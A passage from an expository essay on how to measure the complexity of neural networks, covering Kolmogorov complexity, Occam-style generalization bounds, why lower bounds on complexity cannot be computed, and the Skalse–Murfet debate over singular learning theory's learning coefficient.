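For an unfinished network, the learning coefficient already fails at the start, as most of its row in the table shows.

**The choice of prior or code.** Using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, is a well-known way to remove the dependence on this choice. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines it for functions as well as for stored objects. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) explains why the programming language hardly matters, by analogy with a self-extracting archive. We can turn a program in one language into a program in another by putting an interpreter for the first language in front of it. The shortest-program lengths in the two languages therefore differ by at most the length of the interpreter, whatever the function.

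That constant can be large, though. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, criticizes a popular method of estimating the complexity of short strings because the values it reports are below about 20 bits, while the constant it ignores is much larger than 100. In the running example, the 1.9 bits that separate the volumes of 0.25x and x are likewise meaningful only relative to the prior. The difference between a 50-bit rule and 50,500 bits of stored pairs, however, would remain even with a 10,000-bit interpreter.

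**From weights to function.** If a code gives some weights a short description, the function has a short description too, since we can decode the weights and run the network. A large volume also guarantees a short program for some network that behaves like ours to within the tolerance. The program uses a fixed random-number generator that turns the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on into draws from the prior. If a region has volume V, the first draw to land in it has a number of around 1/V, which takes about −log₂ V bits to write down. The region around 0.25x has volume 0.145, so the number is around 7.

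Neither argument works in reverse, because a simple function can have parameters with a long description or a small volume. The pair (5, 0.05) takes 16 bits but computes a function with a 4-bit description, and the zero function in the linear model has a small volume. Flatness doesn't guarantee a simple function either, because under logistic loss an arbitrarily flat network can fit random labels. Simplicity also can't be inferred from the learning coefficient's exponent, which is ½ for both 0.25x and x when measured against each network's own outputs.

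**From a guarantee to content.** Bounds on the generalization gap are tighter for networks with short descriptions, but this is not enough to establish the last premise. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that the proof does not depend on simplicity. Short descriptions give good bounds because there are few of them, and any other small set of rules fixed in advance would give equally good bounds.

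Shalizi's example numbers all classification rules in some order and keeps only those whose numbers are m^(m^m), for a prime m up to the number of examples. With 1,000 examples there are 168 such rules. If one of them classifies every example correctly, its error rate is below 0.81% with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as in the Occam bound. The serial number for m = 7 has about 696,000 digits, though that rule could be described briefly as "the rule for m = 7". Shalizi adds that a random set of the same size would serve equally well. Once we fix a random list of 168 rules, each has a name of about 7 bits relative to the list, but in general no short program computes the rule without the list.

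The philosopher Daniel Herrmann went further and proposed "anti-Occam" algorithms, which keep only the most complex hypotheses and supposedly learn just as well. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that the proposal is not well posed, because descriptions can be arbitrarily long, so there may be no most complex hypothesis. They still agree that the number of hypotheses matters and their simplicity does not. They think the advantage of starting with short descriptions is practical. Length cannot go below zero, so a learner that knows nothing about the problem can start with a limit of zero and raise it until the set of hypotheses includes a rule that fits.

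Sterkenburg points out in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that a bound is a statement about what will probably happen when we draw a sample. It takes a further step to conclude that the particular hypothesis we selected from that sample probably has a low error. One such step, which goes back to Ronald Fisher, is to say that either the training error is close to the true error or something exceptional has happened, and to rule out the second. Even then, the conclusion only concerns errors on data from the same source. A network could follow a 50-bit rule on every input the source ever produces and hold a huge lookup table for inputs the source never produces. A held-out test would give the same result with or without the table.

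### At most, but not at least

These premises can establish only an upper bound on a network's complexity, because a lower bound would require ruling out every shorter description, including ones nobody has thought of.

Shen proves that every computable lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity stays below some constant. This result implies that the complexity itself is not computable. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program could certify that particular strings need long descriptions, with no limit on the lengths it can certify. We could then write a search program that tries strings one after another and prints the first one certified to need more than a million bits. The search program needs a fixed part, say 10,000 bits, and 20 more bits for the number one million. A program of 10,020 bits would then have printed a string that needs over a million, which is a contradiction.

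The limit applies to mathematical proofs as well. Gregory Chaitin proved that a formal theory whose theorems are all true can prove that a string needs more than c bits only if c is below some constant. Shen roughly estimates that this constant is at most 100,000 for most natural choices. If we toss a coin a million times, the result almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000, but we cannot prove this in standard mathematics. A network with finite-precision inputs computes a finite table, which we can write as a string. On Shen's estimate, then, nobody can prove that a given network's function needs more than about 12.5 kilobytes, however large the network is.

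We can approximate Kolmogorov complexity from above by running every short program for longer and longer and keeping the shortest one that has produced the right output so far. The estimate eventually falls to the true value, but as Vitányi explains, we can't in general tell whether it has done so yet. Vitányi's work on compressing files gets around this by assuming that natural data contain mainly the kind of regularity that a good compressor finds, in which case the compressed size is close to the true complexity. This assumption probably doesn't hold for a network's weights, because they start out random.

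Counting is another way to get a lower bound on description length. There are far fewer short descriptions than objects, so most objects must have long ones. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) uses a program with many constants set by coin flips to show that some networks have no short description in the paper's encoding, but this argument can't be used to determine whether a given network is one of them.

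With random labels we can do better, because we know how they arose. Fix a network before flipping the coins, and let S be the number of bits by which it beats guessing on the labels, where guessing costs 1 bit per label. The average of 2^S over all possible labels is exactly 1, so the chance that S reaches B is at most 2^(−B). Dividing the failure probability among all networks, as in the Occam bound, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

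b > S − log₂(1/δ)

for every network with a b-bit description. The half-finished memorizer predicts 500 labels with certainty and guesses the rest, so S is 500. With 95% confidence, its description must be longer than 495 bits in any code fixed before the coins were flipped. The list of stored pairs gave a ceiling of 50,500, so the shortest description in a code that can write such a list lies between the two.

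This floor holds wherever training stops, even if the network has not reached a minimum, because it depends only on the network's actual loss. An analogous floor holds for the KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound. For the 55,000 random labels that Dziugaite and Roy used, that floor can be at most about 38,000 nats. The divergence they computed was 201,131 nats, a ceiling at least five times as high. The argument fails for ordinary labels, because a short rule may determine them.

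### Skalse's objection and Murfet's reply

A long exchange in 2023 concerned whether the learning coefficient measures simplicity at all. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize from modest amounts of data. A network with 500,000 weights can fit 50,000 images in many ways, most of which would fail on new images, yet training usually finds a good one. Skalse attributes this to the network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some functions rather than others that fit equally well. For a Bayesian learner, the prior over weights and the map from weights to functions determine this bias, and Skalse objects that singular learning theory abstracts away from both. Under its theorem, regions with a low coefficient eventually dominate the posterior, but the functions in those regions need not be simple.

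Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights that computes polynomials of degree up to 4. Skalse claims that it favours a complicated polynomial over a simple one. Daniel Murfet's comments on the post describe the constant term as a single weight, the coefficient of x as a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The only data point is (1, 1), which the constant 1 and x⁴ both fit.

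The calculation doesn't support this. With one data point, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients, and changing the constant term always changes that sum, so the learning coefficient is ½ at every exact fit. With enough data to determine all five coefficients, each adds ½, and the learning coefficient is 5/2 whether the true function is 1 or x⁴. The multiplicities are 11 and 7, which gives the constant a small advantage. But Skalse's general point does not depend on this example. Lau and colleagues constructed a blend of an identity function and a random lookup table that has the property Skalse wanted, since the table has the lower learning coefficient.

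Murfet accepted the general point and replied that it was no contradiction. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify a function from scratch in a universal language. The learning coefficient, in Murfet's account, measures the information needed to make an almost true parameter slightly more accurate within one particular model. A model can therefore need more information for this refinement near a simple function than near a complicated one.

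Murfet then split the puzzle into two questions. The first is how models with more weights than data can generalize at all. Murfet thought singular learning theory came close to answering this, subject to open questions about infinite-data limits and the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular do well on natural data, and Murfet conceded that the theory had no deep answer yet. Skalse called this "basically exactly what my criticism of SLT is". Skalse thought that low coefficients almost certainly go with simple functions in neural networks, but that proving this from the theory would take further assumptions. Murfet said only that the coefficient and Kolmogorov complexity are related but not the same.

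They still differed on what to study. Skalse prefers to study the map from weights to functions, on the theory that randomly drawn weights produce a particular function of complexity K with probability roughly 2^(−K). That probability is the local volume, so this treats volume as a stand-in for simplicity. Another commenter on the post noted a weakness that the linear model above also shows. A simple map cannot give large volumes to complicated functions, but this limit also holds for polynomial fitting, and it does not guarantee large volumes for simple functions. The claim specific to neural networks, that many useful simple functions do have large volumes, rests on experiments.

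Of the two accounts, Murfet's poses the bigger problem for an unfinished network. It describes refining a parameter that is already nearly true, and (0.5, 0.5) is 0.281 nats away from the truth. If we measure loss against the network's own outputs, as Ji and colleagues do, there is something to refine, but we then learn how much harder it becomes to match the network's current behaviour as the required precision increases.

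Murfet also gave a formula that connects the coefficient to performance, in which the average population loss of a posterior sample is

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n.

Here L₀ is roughly the lowest loss available, and ν, another quantity from the theory, measures how much the posterior's losses fluctuate. To apply the formula to a trained network, Murfet has to allow what the comment calls "some hand-waving" between training steps and numbers of samples. In the two-weight network, λ and ν are both ½, so with 1,000 examples the formula predicts an excess loss of 0.001. The stopped network's excess is 281 times as large. The formula gives that excess only when n is about 3.6, but it is valid only when n is large.
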